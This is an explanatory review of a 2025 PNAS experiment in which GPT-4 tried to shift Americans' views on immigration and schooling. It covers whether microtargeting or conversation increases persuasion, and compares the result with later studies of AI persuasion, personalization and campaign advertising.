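# Do Microtargeted or Interactive AI Messages Persuade More? The 2025 Experiments of Argyle, Busby, Gubler and Colleagues

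## What did the study test, and how?

In May 2024, a team at Brigham Young University in Utah had GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI, argue with about 3,700 Americans about immigration and public schooling in two survey experiments. An LLM is an AI system trained to generate text. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4's messages typically moved people's answers to policy questions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points toward the position it argued for. Tailoring the messages to their readers didn't clearly increase the effect, and neither did turning them into a conversation.

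Seven researchers, three in political science and four in computer science, published the study in May 2025 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Campaigns, advertisers and health agencies want to know why some messages change minds and others don't, but decades of research have produced conflicting answers. Unlike a printed leaflet, an LLM can write for one particular reader and respond to what that reader says. Each ability matches a long-standing theory of persuasion.

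### The two theories

Many people in marketing and politics believe that a message is more persuasive when it suits the person receiving it. Gass and Seiter, in a textbook that Argyle and colleagues quote, treat this as perhaps the most important lesson in the field: "the persuader moves the message to the receiver." Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, describe experiments in which Snyder and DeBono showed people two kinds of advertisement. For coffee, the image ad evoked a cozy evening by candlelight, and the factual ad listed the flavors. People who care a lot about the impression they make on others would pay more for products with image ads, while people who care less would pay more for those with factual ads.

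Political microtargeting means writing a message to suit one recipient's demographic traits and political views. Campaigns use it widely. Enough people believe it works that a member of the US Congress reintroduced a bill in 2021 to ban microtargeted political ads.

The other theory, the elaboration likelihood model, is Petty and Cacioppo's own. Elaboration is the mental effort a person puts into weighing an argument. In their example, a Treasury secretary proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, reworks his own taxes under the new rules and lists the pros and cons. He is taking the central route, judging the plan on the merits of the arguments. Another backs the plan because the secretary seems credible, or rejects it because he finds any tax increase unacceptable. He is taking the peripheral route, relying on a cue such as who is speaking or how many arguments there seem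 to be. Which route people take depends on their motivation, such as whether the issue affects them, and their ability, including whether they know enough to judge and whether anything is distracting them. When either is low, people rely more on cues.

Petty and Cacioppo claim that careful scrutiny makes strong arguments look stronger but also exposes weak ones, so more thought doesn't always mean more persuasion. People with a stake in their old view may also spend the extra effort on finding objections. Petty and Cacioppo do predict that change through the central route will last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and do more to guide behavior. Argyle and colleagues describe the model as predicting larger change as well as more durable change. Their experiments could test only whether the change was larger, because they measured attitudes right after the message and not again later.

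When people meet information that contradicts a strongly held view, they often argue back in their heads, which can cancel or even reverse the message's effect. The study's least familiar treatment, motivational interviewing, is meant to avoid this reaction. *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, 2025) describes it as a widely used talk therapy with which clinicians guide clients toward healthy behavior change. The counselor asks questions and reflects the answers back, so that clients find their own reasons to change and have no argument to resist. Argyle and colleagues expected the same technique to work well on political opinions.

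### Why use an LLM as the persuader?

Both theories are hard to test with human persuaders, because changing the one thing of interest tends to change other things too. To tailor messages, researchers can write a handful in advance and match them to people by fixed rules, but then the result depends on how good the messages and rules are. Or a person can write each message on the spot, which adds a delay and a human presence that the generic message lacks. Elaboration is even harder to test, because researchers can't directly make people think deeply. They have tried raising people's motivation, giving them a different task, or comparing people who already differ in political sophistication, but each time the groups differ in more than how deeply they think.

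GPT-4 could write a new message for each participant within the same online survey while keeping the tone and aim constant. Argyle and colleagues liken the model to a very well-trained confederate, an actor whom psychologists plant in a laboratory experiment. Because the wording was new for each participant, the results don't depend on the quirks of a single text chosen by a researcher. The messages gave no explicit sign of which party or group was behind them, since earlier research had found that strong signs of this kind hinder persuasion.

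The team registered two hypotheses before collecting data. The first was that all four kinds of persuasive message would move attitudes toward their position, compared with a control group. The second was that the effects would increase in this order: a generic one-shot message, which is a single text that the participant reads without replying; a microtargeted one-shot message; interactive direct persuasion, a six-turn chat in which GPT-4 argues for its side; and a motivational interview of the same length.

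### One participant's session

Participants in the immigration study signed up through CloudResearch, a company that recruits people for online surveys, and were paid $3. They gave their consent, passed a test that screens out bots, and said how important immigration was to them and how much politics interested them. They then answered the study's three key questions: whether the government should spend more or less on securing the border, whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, and whether they favored changing the rules on businesses to make it easier to sponsor immigrant visas. Each answer was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the three into one score.

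Next, the participant gives her age, gender, race or ethnicity, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, city and state, party and ideology, and answers an attention-check question. The survey then assigns her at random to one of six arms, each with roughly 310 people. In the four persuasive arms, GPT-4 argues against her position. For example, if she wants less immigration, it argues for more.

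Afterwards she answers the three policy questions again. Her attitude change is the difference between the two scores, positive if she moved toward the message's position. Asking each participant twice makes the estimate more precise because her later answers are compared with her own earlier ones.

She then reports how confident she is in her views, how likely she would be to vote for a candidate who holds the position GPT-4 defended, and how persuasive she found the message. Four items then measure democratic reciprocity, the willingness to see political opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect while still disagreeing with them. Near the end, she says who she thinks created what she read, with a chatbot among the options.

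The immigration study had 1,862 participants. Another 1,819 followed the same steps for K-12 education (kindergarten through twelfth grade). They answered three questions, about parents' control over which controversial topics public schools teach, government efforts to keep teachers' social and political views out of the classroom, and the amount of class time for controversial topics. Argyle and colleagues chose education partly because they expected it to reverse the partisan roles. They expected liberals to be less flexible on immigration and conservatives to be keener to regulate what schools teach.

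Both samples roughly matched the US census on gender, age and race or ethnicity. They had about as many Republicans as Democrats, but more participants began with conservative views than liberal ones on both issues. On immigration, 46% began on the conservative side of the policy questions and 27% on the liberal side, with the rest neutral. On schools, the figures were 51% and 19%. So the study mostly measured how well GPT-4 argues for liberal positions to people who don't already hold them.

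### The six arms

| Arm | Participant's background in the prompt? | GPT-4's instructions | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot generic | No | Act as an expert in persuasive messages for the public; work through a set of steps to write one | Read one text |
| One-shot microtargeted | Yes | Act as an expert in persuasive messages for specific people; work through a set of steps and tailor the text, without openly mentioning the person's traits | Read one text |
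| Interactive direct persuasion | Yes | Act as an expert in psychology and persuasion; make the strongest argument, using a list of tactics; don't openly mention the person's traits | Chatted for six turns |
| Interactive motivational interview | Yes | Act as an expert in motivational interviewing; follow a suggested sequence of questions and reflections; introduce no new arguments; don't openly mention the person's traits | Chatted for six turns |
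| One-shot control | No | None for the individual: everyone received the same LLM-written text about board games | Read one text |
| Interactive control | No | Act as a board-game expert; ask open-ended questions about the person's feelings on board games | Chatted for six turns |

People in the chat arms had to complete exactly six turns. At each turn GPT-4 received the whole conversation so far, so it could respond to what the participant had already said.

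People sometimes change their answers just because a survey asks the same question twice, or because they have spent a few minutes with a chatbot. The board games let the study account for these effects, because control participants go through the same steps without hearing anything about immigration or schools. The two control groups didn't differ significantly on the main outcomes, so Argyle and colleagues pooled them into a single baseline.

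### What each comparison isolates

The study included generic text, tailored text and two kinds of tailored chat, one of which was a motivational interview. The prompts for both chats included the participant's background, so nobody had an untailored persuasive chat with GPT-4. A complete design would cross tailoring with conversation by including a generic chat as well.

Comparing the generic message with the microtargeted one tests almost only tailoring. The format and goal stay the same, and the main difference is whether GPT-4 has the participant's profile and an instruction to use it. But even in the generic arm, the participant's own answers determined which side GPT-4 argued, so no message went to a reader who already agreed with it. A real campaign that sends everyone the same leaflet also reaches people who already agree. The comparison therefore measures how much a persuader who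 already knows which side a reader is on gains from also knowing the reader's age, religion or party.

The closest comparison for testing interaction is between the microtargeted message and the direct chat, since GPT-4 had the participant's background in both. But the chat prompt also gave GPT-4 a different role, supplied tactics from published research on persuasion, and told it to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. The tactics might have made the chat more persuasive, and the imitation might have made it less so, apart from any effect of interaction.

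The direct chat differs from the generic message in both tailoring and interaction, so if the two are equally persuasive, a gain from one could be cancelling out a loss from the other. This matters because the generic message is the baseline for both tailoring and conversation in the paper's main conclusion. Comparing the two chats also gives some evidence on whether it helps for GPT-4 to supply the arguments itself.

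Argyle and colleagues intended the chat to make people think harder about the arguments, a process called elaboration. This is plausible, since it's difficult to reply six times without reading the messages. Lindenberger (2025), in *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, separates objective measures of elaboration, such as having people list their thoughts about a message, from subjective ones, in which people rate how much they thought. The main text of the *PNAS* paper reports neither kind. If a chat is no more persuasive than a single message, then, elaboration may not help, or the six-turn chat may not have produced much of it.

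The main text also doesn't give the lengths of the messages and chats, but Argyle and colleagues report that participants spent anywhere from seconds to a few minutes on them. That is short for a conversation, and they acknowledge that longer ones might have different results.

### A check on the messages, and a programming error

For these comparisons to work, GPT-4 had to argue the same thing in a different way in each arm. Argyle and colleagues checked this with embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. They converted everything GPT-4 wrote for each participant into 1,024 numbers, then reduced those to two and plotted them. Texts from the same arm clustered together, even though the computation used no information about which arm they came from. The one-shot messages were on one side of the plot, with generic and microtargeted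 messages in neighboring but distinct groups, and the chats were on the other.

To remove differences in style, the team then had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, summarize the core argument of each text in one sentence, and mapped the summaries in the same way. The summaries from different arms overlapped heavily, and the main remaining division was between liberal and conservative arguments. In the map of full texts, the motivational interviews had shown hardly any such division, as one would expect, since GPT-4 was instructed to offer no arguments of its own.

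Argyle and colleagues take the overlap as evidence that the quality of the arguments didn't differ across arms. I'd call that too strong if they made more than modest use of it, because a one-sentence summary keeps the thesis and drops the support. Two messages can both be summarized as "immigration helps the economy" even if only one offers figures. The maps are good evidence that tailoring and conversation didn't change GPT-4's main points, but weak evidence about how well it supported them.

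In the immigration study, a programming error also sent every participant with neutral views the case for more immigration, when they should have received a message for a randomly chosen side. This affected about 340 people, over a quarter of those in the persuasive arms. All four arms had the same error, so it can't explain why one did or didn't beat another. It does skew the study's averages, since nearly three-quarters of the persuasive messages argued for more immigration. Argyle and colleagues broke the results down by participants' starting views and concluded that the error hadn't affected their findings. They corrected the code for the education study.

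## How far did the messages move opinion, and could the study have missed a difference?

Argyle and colleagues tested each kind of message on each topic, for eight tests in all. GPT-4's messages moved attitudes toward its position in every test except the motivational interview on immigration, which had no statistically significant effect. The effects were about 0.05 to 0.08 units relative to the control groups, on a two-unit scale. Very few people dropped out partway, so dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

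Dividing by two gives the headline figure of 2.5 to 4 percentage points. These are percentages of the scale's length, not of people. The three policy questions together span 18 steps from one extreme to the other, so one step on one question is worth about 5.6 points. A message would produce an effect of 2.5 to 4 points if it moved 45% to 72% of participants one step on one question and left everyone else where they were, which wouldn't require anyone to switch sides.

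Participants also became more willing to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had defended, by a similar amount and with the same exception. They answered this question only afterwards, so the estimate comes from comparing different people, not the same people before and after. It also relies on what people say they would do, which Argyle and colleagues call an imperfect proxy for behavior.

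| Arm | Policy attitudes and vote support | Democratic reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot generic | Moved toward GPT-4's side on both topics | No significant rise |
| One-shot microtargeted | Moved toward GPT-4's side on both topics | No significant rise |
| Interactive direct persuasion | Moved toward GPT-4's side on both topics | Rose on education only |
| Interactive motivational interview | Moved toward GPT-4's side on education only | Rose on education only |

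The generic message, the microtargeted message and the direct chat moved opinion by similar amounts. Motivational interviewing, which the team had expected to persuade most, was often the weakest. One likely reason is that participants in those interviews had only their own arguments to consider. That would fit the work of the political scientist Alexander Coppock, which the team cites as suggesting that the quality of a message's content matters more than tailoring or elaboration.

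Argyle and colleagues then looked separately at people who began with conservative, liberal and neutral views. GPT-4 was better at moving liberals on schools than on immigration. Its arguments about schools may have been better, or liberals may hold their views on immigration more firmly, and the design can't separate the two. Within each group, the four kinds of message didn't differ significantly, which the team describes as "striking homogeneity." Some of the groups were too small for the lack of a significant difference to mean much. In the education study, only 49 liberals read the generic message and 63 the microtargeted one. A difference between groups that small would have to be more than twice as large as one between the full arms to be detected reliably.

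Changing people's minds about policy mostly didn't make them think better of their opponents. Democratic reciprocity, or respect for opposing views, rose significantly only in the two chats about schools. Argyle and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance of diversity in those chats, so respect for other views was part of the message. The same team had earlier used an LLM to improve the tone of heated political conversations, and reciprocity rose even though people's policy views didn't change. If respect depends so little on agreement, better arguments alone may do little to reduce hostility between American parties.

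### Could the experiments have detected a difference between messages?

Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly made the messages more persuasive, but the experiments could have missed a small difference. Argyle and colleagues say in their introduction that the design could detect differences of 2 percentage points or more. Later they cite a calculation, run after they had collected the data, that lowers the threshold to about 1.5 points.

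The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an experiment of a given size would usually find. By convention, "usually" means 80% of the time. For two arms with *n* people each, it is approximately:

2.8 × SD × √(2/*n*)

SD is the standard deviation of attitude change, a measure of how much the change varied from person to person. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that so that random error makes the result non-significant only one time in five. With about 310 people per arm, the formula gives 0.22 standard deviations.

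Converting this to percentage points requires the standard deviation, which the paper's main text doesn't report. The table shows the conversion for several possible standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of attitude change (units) | Minimum detectable effect in one study | Minimum detectable effect with both studies pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.13 | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |
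| 0.18 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.25 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |

For the 1.5-point claim to hold in each study alone, the standard deviation can't be much above 0.13 units, or slightly more than one step on one question. Most people's answers would have to barely change in either direction. That's possible, since they answered the same three questions only minutes apart, but it's a strict requirement. The largest changes were 12 steps one way and 9 the other.

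The 2-point claim is easier to believe because it holds for standard deviations up to 0.18. Pooling the two studies doubles the size of each arm, and then even the 1.5-point claim holds up to 0.19. But pooling works only if tailoring or conversation helps about equally on both topics. The 1.5-point claim is therefore plausible for the two studies together but much less certain for either alone.

Even if the 1.5-point threshold is right, the experiments could easily have missed a smaller advantage. If microtargeting really adds one point, an experiment with that threshold would find a significant difference a little less than half the time. Added to a 3-point effect, one point would make the message a third more persuasive. A campaign that already had its voters' details could get that improvement at almost no extra cost, because an LLM writes a tailored message about as cheaply as a generic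 one.

This is why "no clear difference" is a weaker finding than "no difference." Researchers can support the stronger claim with an equivalence test, in which they choose the smallest difference that would matter and check whether the data rule out anything that large. The main text doesn't report one. Suppose the threshold were 1.5 points and two arms came out exactly level. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, would still extend about one point in each direction.

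Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that small gains may exist, but argue that these would have to be much smaller than persuasion researchers generally expect. They don't give a number for that expectation in the main text. The study is strong evidence against the theories if they imply that tailoring doubles a message's effect, but not if they imply an improvement of a quarter or a third. The team writes in the abstract that neither feature has "much more persuasive effect" than a generic message, which fits the evidence well. Elsewhere, they describe GPT-4 as "approximately equally persuasive" across conditions, a somewhat stronger claim than the data support.

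### How does the effect compare with campaign advertising?

Argyle and colleagues describe their effects as relatively small and similar to those in comparable experiments with human-written messages. They also warn that the effects might shrink outside a survey, where more things compete for people's attention.

A good way to judge the size of an AI's effect is to compare it with that of real campaign material in the same survey. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explains why undocumented students should pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the policy with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot moved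 answers by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video moved them by 0.349, a difference well within chance. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as an AI or as a human.

A five-point scale is four units long, so both effects come to about 9 percentage points by the conversion Argyle and colleagues used. That's more than twice GPT-4's effect. But the teacher's video moved opinion just as much as the chatbot, so the gap may be due more to the topic and the participants than to the AI. People may have less fixed views about college tuition than about border security.

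In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the teacher with 30- to 60-second campaign ads and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The AI again had no advantage, and the ads did slightly better on one of the two outcome measures.

Outside a survey, a campaign first has to get voters' attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of an ad's measured effect would remain if it ran on YouTube as an unskippable ad. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. If 14% also held for GPT-4's messages, their effect of 2.5 to 4 points would shrink to about half a point.

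The team then estimated the cost of each persuaded voter at $100 for video ads and $48 to $74 for chatbots. This comparison strongly favors the chatbots, because it assumes that only 1% of the ads' effect would survive in the real world but that all of the chatbots' effect would. With the experts' median of 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. It is also hard to get people to talk to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues ran an ad on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to do so. The ad reached 8,253 users but led to only 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages.

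Newer models have since persuaded people more than campaign material did, at least in surveys. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. On in-state tuition, a short video of a human advocate raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3 points on average, and each of the four had a larger effect than the video. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 2.5 to 4 points, which measure movement along a scale. Someone who goes from neutral to mild agreement moves only slightly on a scale but is counted here as a new supporter.

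The rest of the evidence that AI persuades more than ads is less direct. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the ad video blank, so Chen and colleagues took their estimate of the ad's effect from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 points for the ad, compared with 13.6 for the models. Their second experiment, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had no ad. The experiments therefore compared only four of the seven models directly with human campaign material, and on only one issue.

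In that second experiment, the models moved opinion by 17 to 26 points when they argued for the liberal side and by 8 to 12 when they argued for the conservative side. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the models argue better for liberal positions or the conservative participants were easier to move. Most of GPT-4's messages in the Brigham Young study argued for liberal positions, so its average effect may not show how persuasive it could be for a conservative campaign.

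Coverage of AI persuasion also uses benchmarks from other studies. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, describe a *Nature* experiment in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. They say this is roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. That shift matches GPT-4's best results and is arguably more impressive, since many voters have firm views on presidential candidates. But the ad figures come from earlier experiments, and Chen and colleagues caution that an ad's effect in one survey may not hold in another with different participants and a different setting.

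By 2026 standards, GPT-4's effect looks small. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured agreement with British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, which is close to the measure in the Brigham Young study. Ordinary people hired to persuade participants by text chat moved their agreement 4.7 points more than a control conversation did, already a larger effect than GPT-4's, and recent AI models beat those amateurs by another 8.2 points. The issues, country and conversation length all differ from the 2024 experiments, so better models may not explain the whole gap between GPT-4 and the recent models.

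## Does tailoring a message to its reader add persuasion?

Many people fear that campaigns will use AI to turn personal data into cheap, automatic propaganda tailored to each voter. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, link much of the press coverage of microtargeting to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target ads in the 2016 US presidential election. Software could already estimate someone's personality from Facebook likes or card spending, as Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) explain in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, but people had to write the messages to suit each personality. An LLM can now write those messages too.

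The European Union has regulated targeted political ads under a law that has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, political ads must carry labels that show who paid for them and, if they are targeted, which audience they are aimed at. The law also sets conditions on targeting, and it covers any political ad shown in the EU, whatever the sponsor's country, as the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) explains.

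Meta and Google responded by ending political ads in the EU. Meta called the requirements unworkable in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Who Targets Me, which tracks online political ads, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that legislators went too far by adding rules on targeting to what should have been a transparency law. The Commission launched a pilot public database of online political ads on 12 October 2026. It also scheduled an *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* for 4 November to review early experience with the law.

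Researchers have tested whether a message persuades people more when an LLM tailors its wording to them. This is narrower than ad targeting, which mostly means choosing who sees an ad.

### GPT-4 and demographic profiles

A year before the *PNAS* study appeared, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four policy issues. Some participants read a generic message. Others read one tailored to between one and nine of their own traits, such as party, race and age. A third group read messages tailored to traits they didn't have. If tailoring works, messages matched to the reader's traits should persuade more than mismatched ones.

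The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion compared with a control group, in percentage points.

| Issue | Generic | Tailored to the right traits | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

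On average, the tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than the generic ones, a gap that chance could explain. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported p-value of 0.226, runs from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8. A large benefit from tailoring is therefore unlikely, but a gain of half a point is quite possible. Giving GPT-4 more traits didn't clearly help either. The clearest average difference was that generic messages beat wrongly tailored ones by about two to one, so a campaign with bad data may do better with generic messages.

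Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also misjudge what particular groups believe, or stereotype them in a way that puts their members off.

Teeny and Matz, two of the business-school researchers behind the 2024 work on personalized persuasion, replied that the experiment didn't rule out effective tailoring by AI. They objected that GPT-4 had barely personalized the messages, and that it should have used richer psychological traits instead of demographic facts. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted that the personalization had been slight. Participants who read correctly tailored messages had been only about 4 points more likely to say the text would best suit someone somewhat similar to themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts also pointed out that they had never ruled out a gain, and had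 described their result as "a lower bound" for what LLMs could do.

They rejected the second objection because party, age and race shape political attitudes and are what campaigns have on file. That is a good answer about what an ordinary campaign could do today, but it doesn't cover what a company with years of someone's private messages could do.

### Rating a message and being persuaded by it

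Matz and colleagues did use psychological traits, and they found benefits. In their first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for opposite personalities, such as one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. The 120 participants rated which ad in each pair was more effective, then took a personality test. More extraverted people tended to prefer the ad for extraverts, and the same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. In a second study with 471 people, the pattern was the same but the effects were smaller. Telling participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no significant difference.

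These results show that people can recognize and prefer an ad that suits them, but not that such an ad changes more minds. Someone may call a message persuasive because she already agreed with it or because it's well written. She may also dislike a message and still change her view slightly. Measuring persuasion requires comparing people's views before and after they see the message, or comparing them with a control group's, as in the *PNAS* study.

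People's ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness can fall without a matching fall in how much it changes their opinions. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot that, in half of the conversations, secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Midway through, the researchers told them about the sensors. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved toward its side about as much as before. Fatigue, rather than the disclosure, could have lowered the ratings, since the disclosure always came at the same point.

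The iPhone studies also had no generic ad. They compared an ad matched to the reader's personality with one written for the opposite personality, which is closest to the comparison between right and wrong traits in the table above. A matched ad can beat a mismatched one and still persuade no better than a good generic ad.

Matz and colleagues later tested other products and political appeals, and some of the outcomes they measured were closer to behavior. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) lists willingness to pay or donate among them. What people say they would pay is still weaker evidence than what they do pay, and neither measures whether a voter has changed her view of a policy.

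### What the 81% figure compares

The most quoted evidence for tailoring comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They assigned 900 people to short online debates against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each participant was randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion.

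When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher (95% CI 26.0% to 160.7%) than with a human opponent who lacked that information. This figure therefore combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 a profile.

Without the profile, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the human baseline, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The profile itself raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49). That would still be a large benefit, but the evidence for it is thin. Salvi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for this comparison, with 150 debates in each condition. Human debaters with the same information did slightly worse than those without it, though the difference was well within chance.

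The format may also matter. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to finish more convinced of the side they had argued for. People who have just spent several minutes defending a position may be harder to persuade than people reading a leaflet, and a tailored reply could help more with them. On the topics where opinions were strongest, personalized GPT-4's advantage over humans was no longer significant.

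Later writers sometimes fail to make clear that the 81.2% gain was measured against human debaters. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data", and as part of a consensus that personalization is decisive. The quoted wording is literally true, since the human debaters had no such data, but a reader would naturally take it as a comparison between two AIs. The two largest studies of AI conversation also show that there is no such consensus.

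### Larger tests in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three UK experiments with 76,977 participants in total. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

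The team personalized the models in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's starting score and written explanation of it to the prompt. The second was to train models further on conversations that included this information plus nine demographic and political facts about each person. For the third, they built a reward model, a second AI system that scores possible replies, and had it use the same information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

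Across all methods and experiments, personalization added 0.43 points (95% CI 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point in any experiment. So tailoring does seem to work, but the effect is small. It is about 5% of the 8.34 points by which a model moved people when told only to be as persuasive as it could. By comparison, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Moral reframing, in which the persuader puts an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive.

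This also partly answers Teeny and Matz, because a participant's own account of why she holds a view is much more specific than her age or party. But a chat experiment may understate the value of a profile. Even a model that starts with no information about a participant gets some from her replies, so the "unpersonalized" conversations were partly tailored too. A model that writes a single message gets no replies, and Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring with single messages either.

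In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), the *Nature* paper that reported the 3.9-point shift toward Kamala Harris, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues also tested personalization before Poland's 2025 presidential election. Chatbots argued for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, and in one version the researchers removed personalization from the instructions. The standard chatbots raised the share of people who said they would vote for Trzaskowski by 9.5 percentage points and for Nawrocki by 6.3. Removing personalization made no significant difference to either figure. However, the confidence interval for the Trzaskowski effect runs from 4.5 to 14.4 points, so the researchers could easily have missed a gain of a point or two from personalization.

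One of their results favors tailoring. Among people who already supported Trzaskowski, the standard, personalized chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points. Without personalization, the effect was 5.2 points weaker, which left no increase. Personalization might therefore help a campaign get its own supporters to the polls. But this result comes from one subgroup, and the other half of the experiment doesn't support it, since the standard chatbot didn't make Nawrocki's supporters any more likely to vote.

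Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, note that an after-the-fact analysis of Lin and colleagues' other experiments ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. Such an analysis can mislead, because chatbots may personalize more when people talk openly about themselves, and those people may be easier to persuade anyway. When the researchers randomly assigned who received personalized answers, they found no significant difference.

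In other versions of the chats, Lin and colleagues told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, this reduced the 9.8-point effect on intentions to vote for Pierre Poilievre by 6.9 points. It made no significant difference to vote choice for his rival Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland, so the results for facts are uneven too. Still, the Poilievre reduction was far larger than any effect of personalization that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found.

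### Could the *PNAS* study have detected a gain of 0.43 points?

Argyle and colleagues would have detected a true gain of 0.43 points only about one time in eight, even at their more optimistic detection threshold of about 1.5 points. To detect it 80% of the time, they would have needed about twelve times as many people in each arm, because the required sample size grows with the square of the precision needed.

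Even this may be too high. If tailoring increases a message's effect by 5%, it would add only about 0.15 points to a 3-point effect. The null result from 2025 is therefore compatible with the small positive result from the much larger experiments.

### Richer profiles and other settings

The strongest remaining argument for tailoring is that researchers have mostly given LLMs little information about each reader. Commercial chatbots can now remember months of conversation, including things people wouldn't tell a pollster. This could plausibly make tailored messages more persuasive, but *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, presents the claim that broader profiles change opinions more only as a hypothesis.

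Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested personalization with richer information, in conversations about relationship problems. For five days, 992 people talked with a chatbot that had no personal information, summaries of their earlier chats, or a profile from a survey that typically took 26 minutes. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed to people depended more on repeated use than on personalization, but personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The study didn't test political persuasion, so it doesn't show whether months of chat history would help a chatbot change someone's vote.

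A chatbot can also tailor its messages to live signals from the person's body. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it had heart-rate and pupil data, compared with 12 of 46 when it didn't. With only 24 participants, the result justifies a larger study but is not strong enough to rely on. The chatbot with the data also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions, so the signals may not explain the difference.

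Experiments outside politics have given mixed results. Yazan and colleagues had 407 people decide on a budget for a fictional flood barrier, and then had an AI assistant argue against the experts' advice. The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, but for some participants it explained them in terms of their own job, studies or hobbies. Tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive. A warm tone alone also reduced persuasion, and the two together were about as persuasive as the plain version. Clumsy tailoring may be part of the reason, because the assistant announced that it was using the person's background, whereas GPT-4 in the *PNAS* study had instructions not to mention it.

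*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested charity appeals in two experiments. Personalization helped in one experiment, and tailoring to the wrong traits made appeals less effective in the other. Participants could donate part of a real bonus, but the bonus was only ten cents.

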